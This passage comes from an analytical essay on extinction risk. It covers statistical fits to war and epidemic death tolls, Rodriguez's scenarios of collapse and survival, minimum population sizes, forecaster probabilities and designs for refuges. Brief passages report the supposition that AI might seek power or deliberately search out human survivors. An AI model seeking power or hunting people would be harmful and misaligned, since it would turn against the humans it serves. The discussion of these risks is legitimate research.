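His model could rule out only a dramatic change, and he thought there was substantial evidence for mechanisms that make war less likely, such as alliances and trade. He called the apparent stability "a profound mystery", given how much population, technology and the number of states have changed since 1823. He cited his own paper and Cirillo and Taleb's 2015 paper on violent conflict to support the point that a long peace need not mean a lower chance of large wars. Cederman's warning that political conditions can change, as they have between democracies, is therefore reasonable, but we cannot yet confirm from the record of wars that they have changed enough to matter.

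The data count only battle deaths, which limits what we can infer from them about extinction. Battle deaths cannot exceed the number of people who fight, so a line fitted to them has to end well below the world's population, unless total deaths continue along the same line. Total deaths can be much larger. Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, puts the toll of the Second World War at 70 million, more than four times its battle deaths.

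Clauset used absolute numbers because he saw little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. If he is right, doubling the population would have a larger effect under the soft cutoff than halving the survival threshold, although Hanson treated the two as equivalent.

### Two curves through the same wars

The table shows how much a lognormal could change the answer. It lists how many of 51 wars would be expected to exceed various sizes under each distribution. The lognormal has a median of 50 deaths and a standard deviation of 3.9 in the natural logarithm of deaths, and only the part above 7,061 deaths is used. The median and standard deviation were chosen by hand as an illustration, not fitted to the data. The last row gives the yearly chance of a war severe enough to kill 6.6 billion people, at Clauset's rate of 51 wars above 7,061 deaths in 181 years.

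| Severity | Power law, α = 0.53 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Over 26,625 | 25.2 wars | 26.8 wars |
| Over 100,000 | 12.5 wars | 12.8 wars |
| Over 1 million | 3.7 wars | 2.8 wars |
| Over 10 million | 1.1 wars | 0.4 wars |
| Over 6.6 billion | 1 in 5,200 a year | 1 in 450,000 a year |

The real list has 24 wars with at least 26,625 deaths, which is consistent with both columns. An expected count of four wars would vary by about two in either direction by chance, so the middle rows cannot show which distribution fits better. The Second World War favours the power law, but under the lognormal there is still about a one in four chance that at least one of 51 wars would be that large. The two distributions diverge quickly at sizes beyond the data. Under the hard cutoff, the lognormal makes extinction through war nearly ninety times less likely than the power law does. Under the soft cutoff,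 the yearly chance of fewer than a hundred survivors falls below one in a billion billion.

The lognormal also weakens Hanson's claim about where the expected deaths lie, but does not overturn it. Wars that kill more than ten million people would still account for about three quarters of expected deaths. Wars that kill more than a tenth of humanity would account for about 29 per cent, compared with 82 per cent under the power law with α = 0.53. If the lognormal is right, great wars are still more worrying than small ones, but the most worrying are those that would kill hundreds of millions of people rather than everybody.

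When several distributions fit equally well, Clauset and colleagues recommended choosing one with a plausible mechanism behind it. Cederman proposed a mechanism for war, a model in which conflicts spread from state to state as a slide in a sandpile spreads from grain to grain. This explains why wars would have no typical size while they still have room to spread, but it gives no reason to expect the power law to hold once a war has drawn in every state, which is where the extinction estimates begin.

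### What a small change in the exponent does

Anyone who accepts the power law still has to choose an exponent, α. The table assumes a population of 6.6 billion and keeps the rate of wars that kill ten million people at about one every 73 years, the value in Cederman's line. For larger wars, it changes only α, using Cederman's value, Clauset's, and the values one standard error above and below Clauset's.

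| α | Yearly chance of extinction, hard cutoff | Yearly chance of fewer than 100 survivors, soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 0.46 | 1 in 1,450 | 1 in 5.7 million |
| 0.53 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 32 million |
| 0.60 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 180 million |

Using Clauset's exponent instead of Cederman's lowers the hard-cutoff chance by a factor of 2.2 and the soft-cutoff chance by a factor of 19. These factors are 660^0.12 and (44 billion)^0.12, where 0.12 is the difference in α, and 660 and 44 billion are the multiples by which the two estimates extrapolate beyond a war that kills ten million people.

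The estimates also depend on the choice of fixed point. On Clauset's own line, a war with ten million battle deaths happens only about once in 170 years. Extending that line all the way gives an annual probability of 1 in 5,200 with the hard cutoff, as in the previous table, and about 1 in 72 million with the soft one. The hard-cutoff estimates differ by at most a factor of about five, as long as the power law holds. The soft-cutoff estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred even among researchers who agree on the data and the power law.

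### Epidemics and the record of great catastrophes

Hanson used an exponent of 0.26 for epidemics and cited a 1997 article by Rhodes, Jensen and Anderson on the behaviour of simple epidemics. While working on the paper, he also extrapolated epidemic sizes to the whole world in a blog post, *Epidemics are 98% Below Average*. He calculated that a world of ten billion people would have an average of 42 million infections a year. Epidemics at least that large would occur in only 1.25 per cent of years, and most of the average would come from the 0.3 per cent of years in which everybody on Earth caught the disease.

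These figures are consistent, since ten billion is 238 times 42 million and 238^0.26 is 4.1, which reduces 1.25 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The same power law implies that an epidemic with more than a thousand cases occurs somewhere in the world in only about one year in five, which is far too rare for infectious disease in general. Hanson was writing about a particular sort of epidemic, but the result depends heavily on the exponent. At 0.26, an epidemic ten times larger is only 1.8 times rarer, so a modest rate of small outbreaks implies a worldwide infection about every three centuries. Hanson was also counting infections rather than deaths, and a disease could infect everybody without killing many of them.

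Historical death tolls allow a rough check. Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters and divided each death toll by the world's population at the time. He found seventeen events that killed at least one per cent of humanity in less than a decade, of which eight were famines, five were epidemics and four were wars. The two deadliest were the Black Death, which killed 27 per cent, and the Plague of Justinian, which killed 15 per cent. The deadliest war, the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China, killed 4.6 per cent, and the Second World War killed 3.1 per cent.

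Steinhardt found that catastrophes killing more than one per cent of humanity become about ten times rarer for each tenfold increase in the share killed, which is an α of one. He put the rate at 2 per cent a year for those that kill at least one per cent, based on the eleven since 1500, and at 0.2 per cent a year for those that kill at least ten per cent. Between 0.1 and one per cent the slope is flatter. The frequency falls only fourfold, from 0.08 to 0.02 a year, which corresponds to an α of about 0.6. A lognormal would also steepen as events grow, but gaps in the record could produce the same pattern, since historians are more likely to have missed a famine that killed one person in a thousand than one that killed one in fifty. Steinhardt thought such gaps were very likely, because the number of catastrophes seems to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every kind of event, even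 famines.

Applying the maximum-likelihood formula to his 17 events, with m at one per cent, gives an α of 1.4 ± 0.3. The five epidemics alone give 0.7 ± 0.3. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a reliable exponent needs at least about fifty events, so neither figure deserves much weight. Epidemics could well have an α below one, as Hanson thought, but five events are too few to distinguish 0.26 from a value close to one.

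Extending Steinhardt's line to 100 per cent under the hard cutoff gives a catastrophe severe enough to kill everybody about once in 5,000 years. This rate covers all kinds of catastrophe but is close to the figure from Clauset's line for war alone. Under the soft cutoff, with α at one and eight billion people alive, the yearly chance of fewer than a hundred survivors would be about 1 in 400 billion. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years, which is hard to reconcile with an extinction rate of one in 5,000 years if the line applied throughout that time. Either the largest events are rarer than the line implies or something like the soft cutoff has kept them from killing everybody.

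### Extinction estimates from other curves

Some later analyses use software to choose the distribution. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a 2024 forum post, measures conflict deaths in each year as a fraction of the world's population, instead of deaths in each war. It covers only the deadliest tenth of years, in which conflict killed between 0.175 and 0.63 per cent of humanity. All 111 types of distribution in a standard software library were fitted to these data, and the preferred ones were those whose curves lay closest to the histogram. The post's subtitle, "Yet again, not on priors", means that past conflicts alone give little reason to expect one that kills everybody.

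This avoids Hanson's commitment to a single family of curves, but the choice among 111 families still depends on data that stop at 0.63 per cent, and extinction would be about 160 times larger. Most of the deadliest years lie near the bottom of that range, so the fit there largely determines which curve is chosen. The few worst years, which are the most informative about the tail, have little influence. The warning from Clauset and colleagues applies here, because curves that fit equally well over a range of less than a factor of four can differ enormously beyond it.

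Splitting wars into years also changes the question. The Second World War killed 3.1 per cent of humanity in total by Steinhardt's count, but no single year in the post's data reaches a quarter of that. A war that killed everybody over ten years might not produce one extraordinary year until near the end. Estimates of this kind differ from Hanson's for at least three reasons that have little to do with new evidence. They use a different unit, leave out the smaller events that pulled his exponent down, and allow the curve to bend. The last two tend to make extinction look rarer.

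### Weapons that are newer than the data

All these methods assume that the largest events will come from the same process as the recorded ones. Earthquakes have physical limits, so the power law overstates the risk from the largest ones. For war it could understate the risk, because nuclear weapons have existed for only part of the record and no war has yet involved a large exchange of them.

Hanson wrote that allowing nations to have nuclear weapons can discourage small wars but encourage large ones. Weapons with that effect would make mid-sized wars rarer and the largest wars more common, so a power law fitted to mid-sized wars would understate the danger. Steinhardt similarly regards nuclear weapons as dangerous because they raise the worst-case damage from war and act somewhat like a natural disaster. Clauset observed that a large war between major powers today "could be very large indeed".

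Clauset's finding that the pattern of wars has not visibly changed is weak evidence about the very largest wars. He tested the frequency of wars with tens of thousands of deaths, and a change could affect only the very largest. His fitted line implies a war with more than 100 million battle deaths about once in 560 years. If nuclear weapons had made such wars ten times as frequent, the chance of seeing none in the eighty years since 1945 would still be about 24 per cent. Eighty years without a nuclear war are also compatible, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with a yearly chance of nuclear war as high as 3.7 per cent.

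Steinhardt argues that newness alone cannot raise a technology's risk far above the historical rate, because many technologies have appeared over the centuries and, by his count, none has caused a catastrophe that killed one per cent of humanity. He thinks a technology deserves special concern if it resembles the causes of past catastrophes. In his analysis, these causes either start on a very large scale, as a change in climate does, or can spread by copying themselves or by coordinating many people. Engineered pathogens can copy themselves, and he places AI in the same group because it can be copied and may be able to coordinate and seek power.

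The argument is sound about the general rate, but it doesn't establish how severe a catastrophe from such a technology would be. A pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible does not belong to the same population of events as measles or the Black Death, so the sizes of past epidemics are little evidence of how many people it could kill.

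## Would the survivors of a near-total catastrophe die out?

A catastrophe that killed nearly everybody could still leave survivors in places where it did less damage. Whether humanity then survived would depend on the following months and the next few generations. Hanson assumed that, near the point of extinction, social collapse would kill forty-nine of every fifty people still alive. His account of collapse explains deaths on that scale when billions of people lose the systems that feed them. It explains much less once only thousands remain, because they have more food and land per head and other dangers matter more.

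### Why a collapse would kill people

Hanson thought social capital was the crucial kind of capital that a society accumulates. By this he meant the ways people coordinate, from families dividing up chores to courts settling disputes. Places with a lot of it can recover quickly from wars that devastate their other capital, and places with little can stay poor even after outsiders contribute huge resources.

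A disaster destroys some kinds of capital more than others, leaving the rest in the wrong proportions. After a hurricane, petrol, wood and fresh water become far more valuable relative to other goods. Many people resist letting prices rise to ration what is left, and resentment of the lucky owners adds to the theft and loss of cooperation that Hanson expected in any severe crisis. Once people also stop trusting banks and paper money, trade shrinks. Regions that specialise in one product, such as fuel or grain, can no longer exchange it for everything else they need, so local shortages spread.

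Hanson's evidence for this was indirect. He cited the gap between the exponents for energy and for deaths, though collapse need not be the cause of that gap. He also cited recent decades, in which fairly minor external shocks often led to much larger falls in economic growth. For ancient societies, he preferred research that attributes most known collapses to changes in climate over theories that societies outgrow their environment or become top-heavy. But that research doesn't establish that the losses were out of proportion to the change in climate, as his definition of collapse requires. For example, a century of low rainfall that included three droughts could have ruined Maya farming directly.

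In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez reported in *The likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* that sociologists who study disasters largely agree that violence is not the most common reaction and that groups tend to cooperate. She doubted that this would hold after a global collapse, because survivors could not expect outside help as people in a flooded city can, and she expected armed groups to seize the remaining food.

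### Societies that lost much of their population

Most Maya cities in the southern lowlands never regained their population, but the Maya did not die out. Cities further north flourished after the southern ones declined, and several million people speak Mayan languages today.

In England, the Black Death and later outbreaks of plague roughly halved the population, which took more than two centuries to return to its earlier size. Output per person held up much better. The plague killed people but left the land, ploughs and mills intact, so labour became scarce, wages rose, and farmers could abandon their poorest fields. A commenter on Rodriguez's post argued that neither the Black Death nor smallpox in the Americas caused a breakdown in food production per survivor.

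So a society can lose a large share of its people without collapsing in Hanson's sense. The comparison also suggests that damage to land and climate may matter more to survivors than the number of deaths, but it rests on only two cases, and historians still argue about the Maya.

The losses in both cases were far below those that would threaten the species. Survivors had neighbours they could trade or live with, and most already knew how to grow food. Few people in a modern city know how, and their supplies depend on electricity and long-distance transport, which medieval villages managed without.

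### Three imaginary catastrophes

Rodriguez asked whether the survivors would die out within about a generation, leaving aside how likely the catastrophes were. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, including power, industrial farming and effective government, failing at the same time for more than six months. She started from a population of eight billion.

| Catastrophe | Killed directly | Left alive | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
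|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| Nuclear war with a nuclear winter | 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| War with nuclear and biological weapons | 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez doubted that the pandemic would cause a worldwide collapse, since four billion people would remain and nothing would be broken. If it did, she estimated that the leftover food and goods would support billions of people for several months to a year. She expected people to fight over these supplies until only 10 to 100 million were left. The supplies would then last one to ten years, long enough for people to learn to farm, fish and hunt. She also estimated that there are one to two billion subsistence farmers, more than 50 million of whom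 would still have the knowledge and resources to feed themselves.

In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight. Rodriguez cited models in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10°C in the Southern Hemisphere. She thought the cooling would last no more than a decade. Farming would probably still be possible in Australia and New Zealand, she thought, and perhaps in parts of South America and central Africa. She based her fallout estimate on a 1983 study, which estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal radiation on about 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere. She scaled this down to the roughly 2,500 megatons in today's American and Russian arsenals and got 7.5 per cent. Meltdowns at some of the world's 440 or so civilian reactors could add to this, but Australia has only one reactor and would stay mostly uncontaminated.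 Her best guess was that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive the famine and fighting.

The 800,000 survivors of the worst war would be better supplied than the billions left by the pandemic. Rodriguez calculated that even the scarcest goods would last them fifty years if nothing spoiled, so in practice decay would determine how long supplies lasted. She worried more that droughts, storms and disease might reduce the survivors to tens of thousands over the following decades, and that small groups might avoid one another for fear of infection. She thought these dangers made extinction 10 to 20 per cent (apparently meaning percentage points) more likely than after the nuclear winter. Her best guess was that extinction would become more likely than not if the catastrophe left somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people, even without damage to infrastructure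 or climate.

Her guesses imply survival rates similar to Hanson's one in fifty. After the pandemic, between one in 40 and one in 400 of the initial survivors would live through the collapse. After the worst war, the population would fall from 800,000 to tens of thousands, leaving between about one in ten and one in eighty. The causes of death are different, however. Hunger and fighting over food would kill most of the pandemic's survivors, but both would ease as the population shrank to a size the supplies could feed, whereas local disasters and isolation become more dangerous as the population shrinks. Hanson's account of envy, theft and broken trade explains the deaths from hunger and fighting, which are the least likely to continue until nobody is left.

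### Many groups, or one shared fate

Rodriguez tested her conclusions with a simple calculation. If the survivors form n groups, each with a probability p of dying out, and the groups' fates are independent, the probability that every group dies out is p^n. With 800 groups of 1,000 people and p at 99 per cent, this is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, it rises to 45 per cent. Rodriguez thought p could be at most 90 per cent for a group of that size, which makes the probability of extinction at most about 1 in 5,000.

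These results depend almost entirely on the assumption that groups die out independently. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that conditions after the catastrophe are bad, with p at 90 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that they are much worse, with p at 99.99 per cent. The average group then has a 91 per cent chance of dying out. If 800 groups faced that risk independently, the chance that all would die out would be far below one in a billion billion. But all the groups face the same conditions, so the true chance is about 0.1 × 0.9999^800, or 9 per cent.

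Rodriguez acknowledged that her figures would be too low if the groups' fates were correlated. She argued that survivors would be far apart and out of touch, so a drought or an outbreak would affect only some of them. This is a good argument about local disasters, but distance offers less protection if a nuclear winter lasts longer than expected or if nobody manages to grow crops in the cold.

### Objections from both directions

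Readers criticised Rodriguez as both too pessimistic and too optimistic. The reader who raised the Black Death thought a pandemic that killed half of humanity could not cause the collapse she described, because the survivors would need half as much food and could keep the best half of the farmland, oil wells and power plants running. This reader put agriculture and energy together at about 15 per cent of the world economy, and the cost of necessities for the surviving half of the population at perhaps 2.5 per cent. Rodriguez had also left livestock out of her food stocks. The world's cattle, sheep, pigs and goats might provide hundreds of billions of person-days of food, and two hundred billion would feed four billion people for seven weeks.

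Another reader replied that workers might stay at home during a pandemic that was killing half the population, and that soldiers could not feasibly replace them. Rodriguez described an experiment on how failures spread. Volunteers each ran an imaginary company that supplied power to ten cities, and chose how much spare capacity to keep. Some could send surplus power between cities, which is cheaper because each city needs less in reserve. In computer simulations, their systems were 35 times more likely than the others to fail in all ten cities at once. The half of the power plants that survivors keep running may therefore be less reliable than the earlier reader's arithmetic implies, although the experiment concerns rare peaks in demand rather than the loss of half the workforce.

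Weapons are a harder problem for her conclusion. She thought that survivors who could barely feed themselves would be unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction, and that one attack could not reach people scattered across the world. A reader objected that some groups might regain the ability to use such weapons before anyone rebuilt the treaties, chains of command and balance of power that restrain their use today. After billions of deaths, some would want revenge even if food was plentiful. Her definition of collapse as the failure of nearly everything everywhere also excluded partial collapses in which a few states keep working arsenals, and these may be more dangerous. The reader who thought her too pessimistic about the pandemic agreed that war was the main concern, but expected most of the risk to come from future arsenals with millions of nuclear weapons instead of thousands.

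One reader suggested that hungry survivors could also wipe out the edible plants and animals, so that the Earth would support fewer hunter-gatherers than in prehistory. Rodriguez had cited David Denkenberger as an expert who did not expect the population to fall below the minimum, even if a disaster blocked much of the sunlight. Denkenberger directs ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters. He replied that he did not expect such a fall but gave extinction "a non-negligible probability".

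"Very unlikely" meant a chance of 1 to 10 per cent. A reader thought this too high for the nuclear winter, because its 800 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 1750, and yields of some major crops have risen more than sixfold since then. The comparison is persuasive about the number of people, but most farmers in 1750 had a normal climate, and today's yields depend partly on fertilisers and pesticides that survivors might not have.

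Rodriguez called her work a first step. She said she spent between 13 and 23 hours on the questions that decide the three cases, including one hour on whether scattered groups would find each other. Her conclusions about the pandemic and the nuclear winter have wide margins, since her estimates could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still leave thousands of people alive. The margin is thin for the worst war, which she expected to leave tens of thousands of people after some decades. A population that size would have roughly even odds of extinction if it had just come through a catastrophe, so her case for survival depends on people having learned to feed themselves by then.

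### How small a group could recover

Hanson based his threshold of a hundred people on two genetic studies, which he cited as evidence that groups of about seventy people colonised Polynesia and the New World. The Polynesian study used mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, so its estimate counts only women, and the whole group was presumably about twice as large. The New World estimate is an effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate. This is usually well below the actual number of people.

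Both studies also concern only groups that succeeded, since groups that died out left no descendants to test. They establish that a very small group can found a large population, but not how often this happens. The successful founders also knew how to live off the land and sea, and the Polynesians brought crops with them. By contrast, Rodriguez described how more than a hundred fit, well-equipped explorers on the Franklin expedition became stranded in the Arctic and slowly died because they did not know the hunting techniques of the local Inuit. Burke and Wills died in Australia, where local people lived partly on nardoo, a plant that gradually depletes the body of vitamin B1 if prepared wrongly. A group of a hundred may therefore be large enough to reproduce but still starve. Rodriguez thought that books would help, and she found almost all the knowledge the explorers had lacked in a single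 popular survival guide.

A population with N breeding members loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variation in each generation. Over ten generations, a hundred people would lose about 5 per cent and ten people about 40 per cent. The loss slows as the group grows, so a few generations at a small size do limited harm. A rule of thumb in conservation biology is that a population needs about 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and about 500 to preserve its ability to adapt. Rodriguez gave the example of the Ashkenazi Jews, whose ten million living members descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They grew by roughly 1.5 per cent a year despite higher rates of several inherited diseases, but they had the support of larger societies around them.

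Estimates of the threshold vary widely. In the same paper, Hanson mentioned that the first humans numbered perhaps ten thousand, which some researchers take as the minimum for a functioning sexual species. Rodriguez used 100 to 1,000 people, but a reader traced that range to Hanson's paper, so it does not independently support Hanson's figure of a hundred. The same reader thought the true number was probably much lower, because even badly inbred groups can grow and natural selection can gradually remove harmful genes. Another noted that biologists' estimates of a minimum viable population usually also allow for disasters and bad luck, which Rodriguez treated separately. Genetics alone might therefore allow a hundred people or fewer to recover, but a population of thousands would be less likely to be wiped out by one bad winter or epidemic.

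Scattered survivors would have trouble finding partners outside their own group. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the land outside Antarctica, each band would have about 1,700 square kilometres, and its neighbours would be roughly 40 kilometres away. With 8,000 people, the distance would be about 400 kilometres. Rodriguez made a similar calculation for 800,000 people and thought groups would very likely meet within a generation. She expected survivors to gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and to have cars and radios for some years. Her calculation ignored oceans and mountains, and a reader pointed out that petrol goes off within three to six months, not the five years she had assumed. Her optimism is reasonable for 800,000 people but doubtful for a few thousand, which is consistent with Hanson's remark that humanity might need many thousands of scattered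 survivors.

Gathering everyone in one place would let survivors find partners but expose them all to the same drought, epidemic or war. A population of a few thousand would be safest as several groups, each large enough to survive alone and far enough from the others to escape the same disaster, but survivors would not necessarily end up distributed this way.

### Living on without industry

Survivors might avoid extinction but never rebuild an industrial society. Rodriguez's estimates exclude this possibility and the risk that centuries of stagnation would eventually end in extinction. One reader wrote that her post only partly reduced their concern, because these outcomes had always worried them more than direct extinction.

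Hanson thought that industry would return even if only a hundred people survived. They could not support it at first, or perhaps even farming, so they would have to start again as hunter-gatherers. Once they could share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did, he expected them to reach present levels of population and productivity within twenty thousand years. That is roughly consistent with the thousand-year doubling time he gave for early farming populations, since growing from a hundred people to 6.6 billion takes 26 doublings, or about 26,000 years.

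He gave a doubling time of 250,000 years for hunter-gatherers, at which a hundred people would need 1.7 million years to reach ten thousand. Survivors spreading into empty land would grow much faster, since prehistoric populations grew slowly because people were slow to invent ways to live in new places. Once the survivors had filled the land, they would need farming to grow further, so the length of the recovery depends mostly on whether they keep farming or have to reinvent it.

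There are good reasons to expect survivors to keep farming. They would inherit potatoes and other crops from all over the world, knowledge of crop rotation, and large amounts of already smelted metal. Even if they lost farming, regaining it does not seem to require extraordinary luck, because people in several parts of the world developed it independently.

It is less certain that survivors would industrialise again, because industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Earlier generations would also have used up the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. Hanson thought this would matter little, since growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. But modern countries that lack coal or oil can import them, which a small isolated society could not do. Leftover goods may also slow recovery. One reader compared the survivors with people in the former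 Soviet Union, who sometimes found it more profitable to sell a factory for scrap than to run it. An economy based on salvage would keep shrinking, people would learn few useful skills, and whoever controlled the leftovers would benefit. Hanson also warned that machines would soon break down and that most books would have little practical use in a tiny society.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. They gave probabilities for various disasters, argued about them in teams and could revise their answers. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within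 five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, so it included some outcomes from which humanity could recover.

Hadshar and the institute listed the superforecasters' median probabilities for each hazard by 2100. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the number of catastrophes expected for each extinction.

| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophes per extinction |
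|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 560 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 9 |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that very few disasters could reduce the population below 5,000. People in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, and even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated groups. The post suggests that tournament participants may have rated AI as the likeliest cause of extinction because AI could deliberately search for survivors.

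Specialists were more pessimistic. Their overall medians were 20 per cent for catastrophe and 6 per cent for extinction, or about one extinction for every three catastrophes. The ratio was one in four for AI (12 and 3 per cent) and about one in fifteen for nuclear weapons (8 and 0.55 per cent).

With an exponent of α = 0.41 and eight billion people, Hanson's hard cutoff implies that about one in 2.6 wars that kill more than a tenth of humanity would kill everybody, and his soft cutoff implies that about one in 860 would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. With Clauset's exponent of 0.53, the figures are one in 3.4 and about one in 6,200. The forecasters' ratios for nuclear weapons, 15 and 54, are between those implied by the two cutoffs. Few of the forecasters are likely to have reasoned from power laws, but their answers imply that people differ in their ability to survive, though by less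 than Hanson's soft cutoff assumes.

The ratios are only a rough guide. A ratio of two medians need not match the ratio that a typical forecaster had in mind, and the catastrophe figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament. The ratio for AI also varies a lot between groups. The 20 per cent of superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers gave medians of 1.82 per cent for catastrophe and 0.088 per cent for extinction, a ratio of 21 instead of 6. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the AI extinction forecasts across both groups ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th.

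People also find it hard to express very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. The effect was probably weaker among superforecasters and specialists, but nobody had tested it on them.

Later work has not resolved the disagreement between the groups. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the record so far gives no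 reason to prefer either group's ratios. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, how short-term accuracy relates to longer-term forecasts will remain unclear until the questions for 2030 resolve.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey of experts, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert expects a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10 per cent chance of one from AI. If progress is slow, the median expert expects a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe. These forecasts cover only catastrophes, so they can't be used to update the ratios in the table.

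The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from other natural hazards, such as asteroids, at 0.0043 per cent, or about 1 in 1.8 million a year. At that rate, the survivors would face a risk of about 1 per cent over the twenty thousand years that Hanson allowed for recovery, and about 5 per cent over a hundred thousand years. The real risk would be higher, because a few thousand people without modern technology would be much easier to wipe out than eight billion with it.

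## What kinds of refuge have been proposed, and what would they cost?

Scattered survivors may lack the skills to feed themselves, lose touch with one another, or die in a single bad winter. Planners of a refuge can address these problems by choosing the people, supplies and location in advance. Designers have suggested mines, submarines, islands and the Moon, at costs from almost nothing to more than a trillion dollars. They disagree mainly about how isolated a refuge must be and whether people must live in it all the time.

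### Hidden rooms in a mine

Hanson imagined secret rooms deep in a mine, with plenty of supplies and ways to watch the surface and block the entrance. Governments had already built something similar to protect their leaders in a nuclear war. He suggested considering whether to adapt those bunkers or build separate refuges for other disasters.

Because a hundred people might have to live by hunting and gathering at first, Hanson suggested filling the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools. They would already have the kind of skills that the men of the Franklin expedition fatally lacked. They would also need the discipline to wait peacefully until it was time to leave. To keep their skills fresh, they could take turns between the refuge and a protected region where they practised simple living. Hanson also proposed trials in which people would live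 in isolation near a refuge for long periods, to find out which designs returned them to a sustainable way of life.

He gave little weight to modern equipment. A refuge full of the goods we value today, he wrote, could be even less useful than the unsuitable medicine, books and computers that charities send to poor countries. If the refuge held too few people for enough genetic diversity, a sperm bank might make up the difference. Otherwise the refuge would have to open at the right moment to help people outside, which would conflict with blocking its entrance.

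Hanson put survival above speed of recovery because he thought it mattered little, "on a cosmic scale", whether humanity took a thousand or a hundred thousand years to regain its present level. If humanity could otherwise last ten million years, a delay of 100,000 years would take up 1 per cent of that time. Removing the delay would then be worth about as much as raising the chance of survival from 50 to 50.5 per cent.

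This understates the value of a quick recovery, because a small population remains exposed to asteroids, eruptions and epidemics until it recovers. Seeds and metal tools that shorten the recovery therefore also improve the odds of survival.

### People inside before the disaster

The philosopher Karim Jebari reached a similar design from safety engineering. *Existential Risks* (Jebari 2014) is about disasters that nobody has foreseen, for which calculating probabilities is little help. Engineers deal with unforeseen failures partly through safety factors, such as limiting a bridge that can carry 100 tons to 50 or even 10. They also use safety barriers, each of which should be able to prevent the disaster alone. The barriers should differ, so that whatever breaks one does not break the rest. A medieval fortress, for example, had a moat, high walls and soldiers with boiling oil.

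Jebari treated a refuge as a barrier against extinction and wanted it underground, isolated, self-sufficient and permanently staffed. Permanent staff matter because a disaster may come without warning. Beckstead noted that even government bunkers might fill too slowly if missiles were already in the air. Having staff inside beforehand also guards against an infection that spreads unnoticed, because a microbe that lies dormant for a long time could enter an empty shelter with the first people to flee there.

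Jebari criticised Hanson on this ground, attributing to him a plan to build shelters and sell the right to enter them, so that a rising price would warn that buyers thought a catastrophe was near. Jebari objected that such shelters would stand empty until the alarm and might hold too few people to repopulate the Earth. The criticism is fair for such shelters, but the plan does not appear in Hanson's 2007 preprint, in which hunter-gatherers seem to stay inside the refuge in rotation.

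### Cut off from the surface

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, set a stricter standard they called surface independence. A surface-independent refuge has no contact with the Earth's surface, so neither the disaster nor desperate survivors can easily reach it. It could be underground, underwater or in space. They also said that people should want to live in the refuge and find it pleasant, and that they should be able to get in if they are outside when disaster strikes and monitor the world so that they know when to leave.

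Food is one difficulty, because a stockpile takes up much of the space and eventually runs out. Growing crops also freshens the air but may make the refuge depend on the surface. Baum and colleagues thought making food chemically would use less energy, but that the food might be less pleasant to eat.

The other difficulty is removing heat, and the amount depends on how the refuge produces its food. A person who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts on average. If lamps and crops turned 2 per cent of their electricity into edible energy, each person would need about 5 kilowatts of lighting, and a hundred people would need 500 kilowatts. A reactor that turned a third of its heat into electricity would have to produce 1.5 megawatts of heat to supply them, and almost all of that heat would have to leave the refuge. Baum and colleagues suggested running pipes through the surrounding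 rock, or building the refuge near flowing groundwater or in ice. Going deeper makes the problem worse, because rock warms by about 25°C with each kilometre.

### Submarines

In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green (2017) preferred submarines, partly because seawater carries heat away easily. A nuclear submarine already makes its own power, oxygen and fresh water. It can hide, move away from danger, and keep out infected or hostile people.

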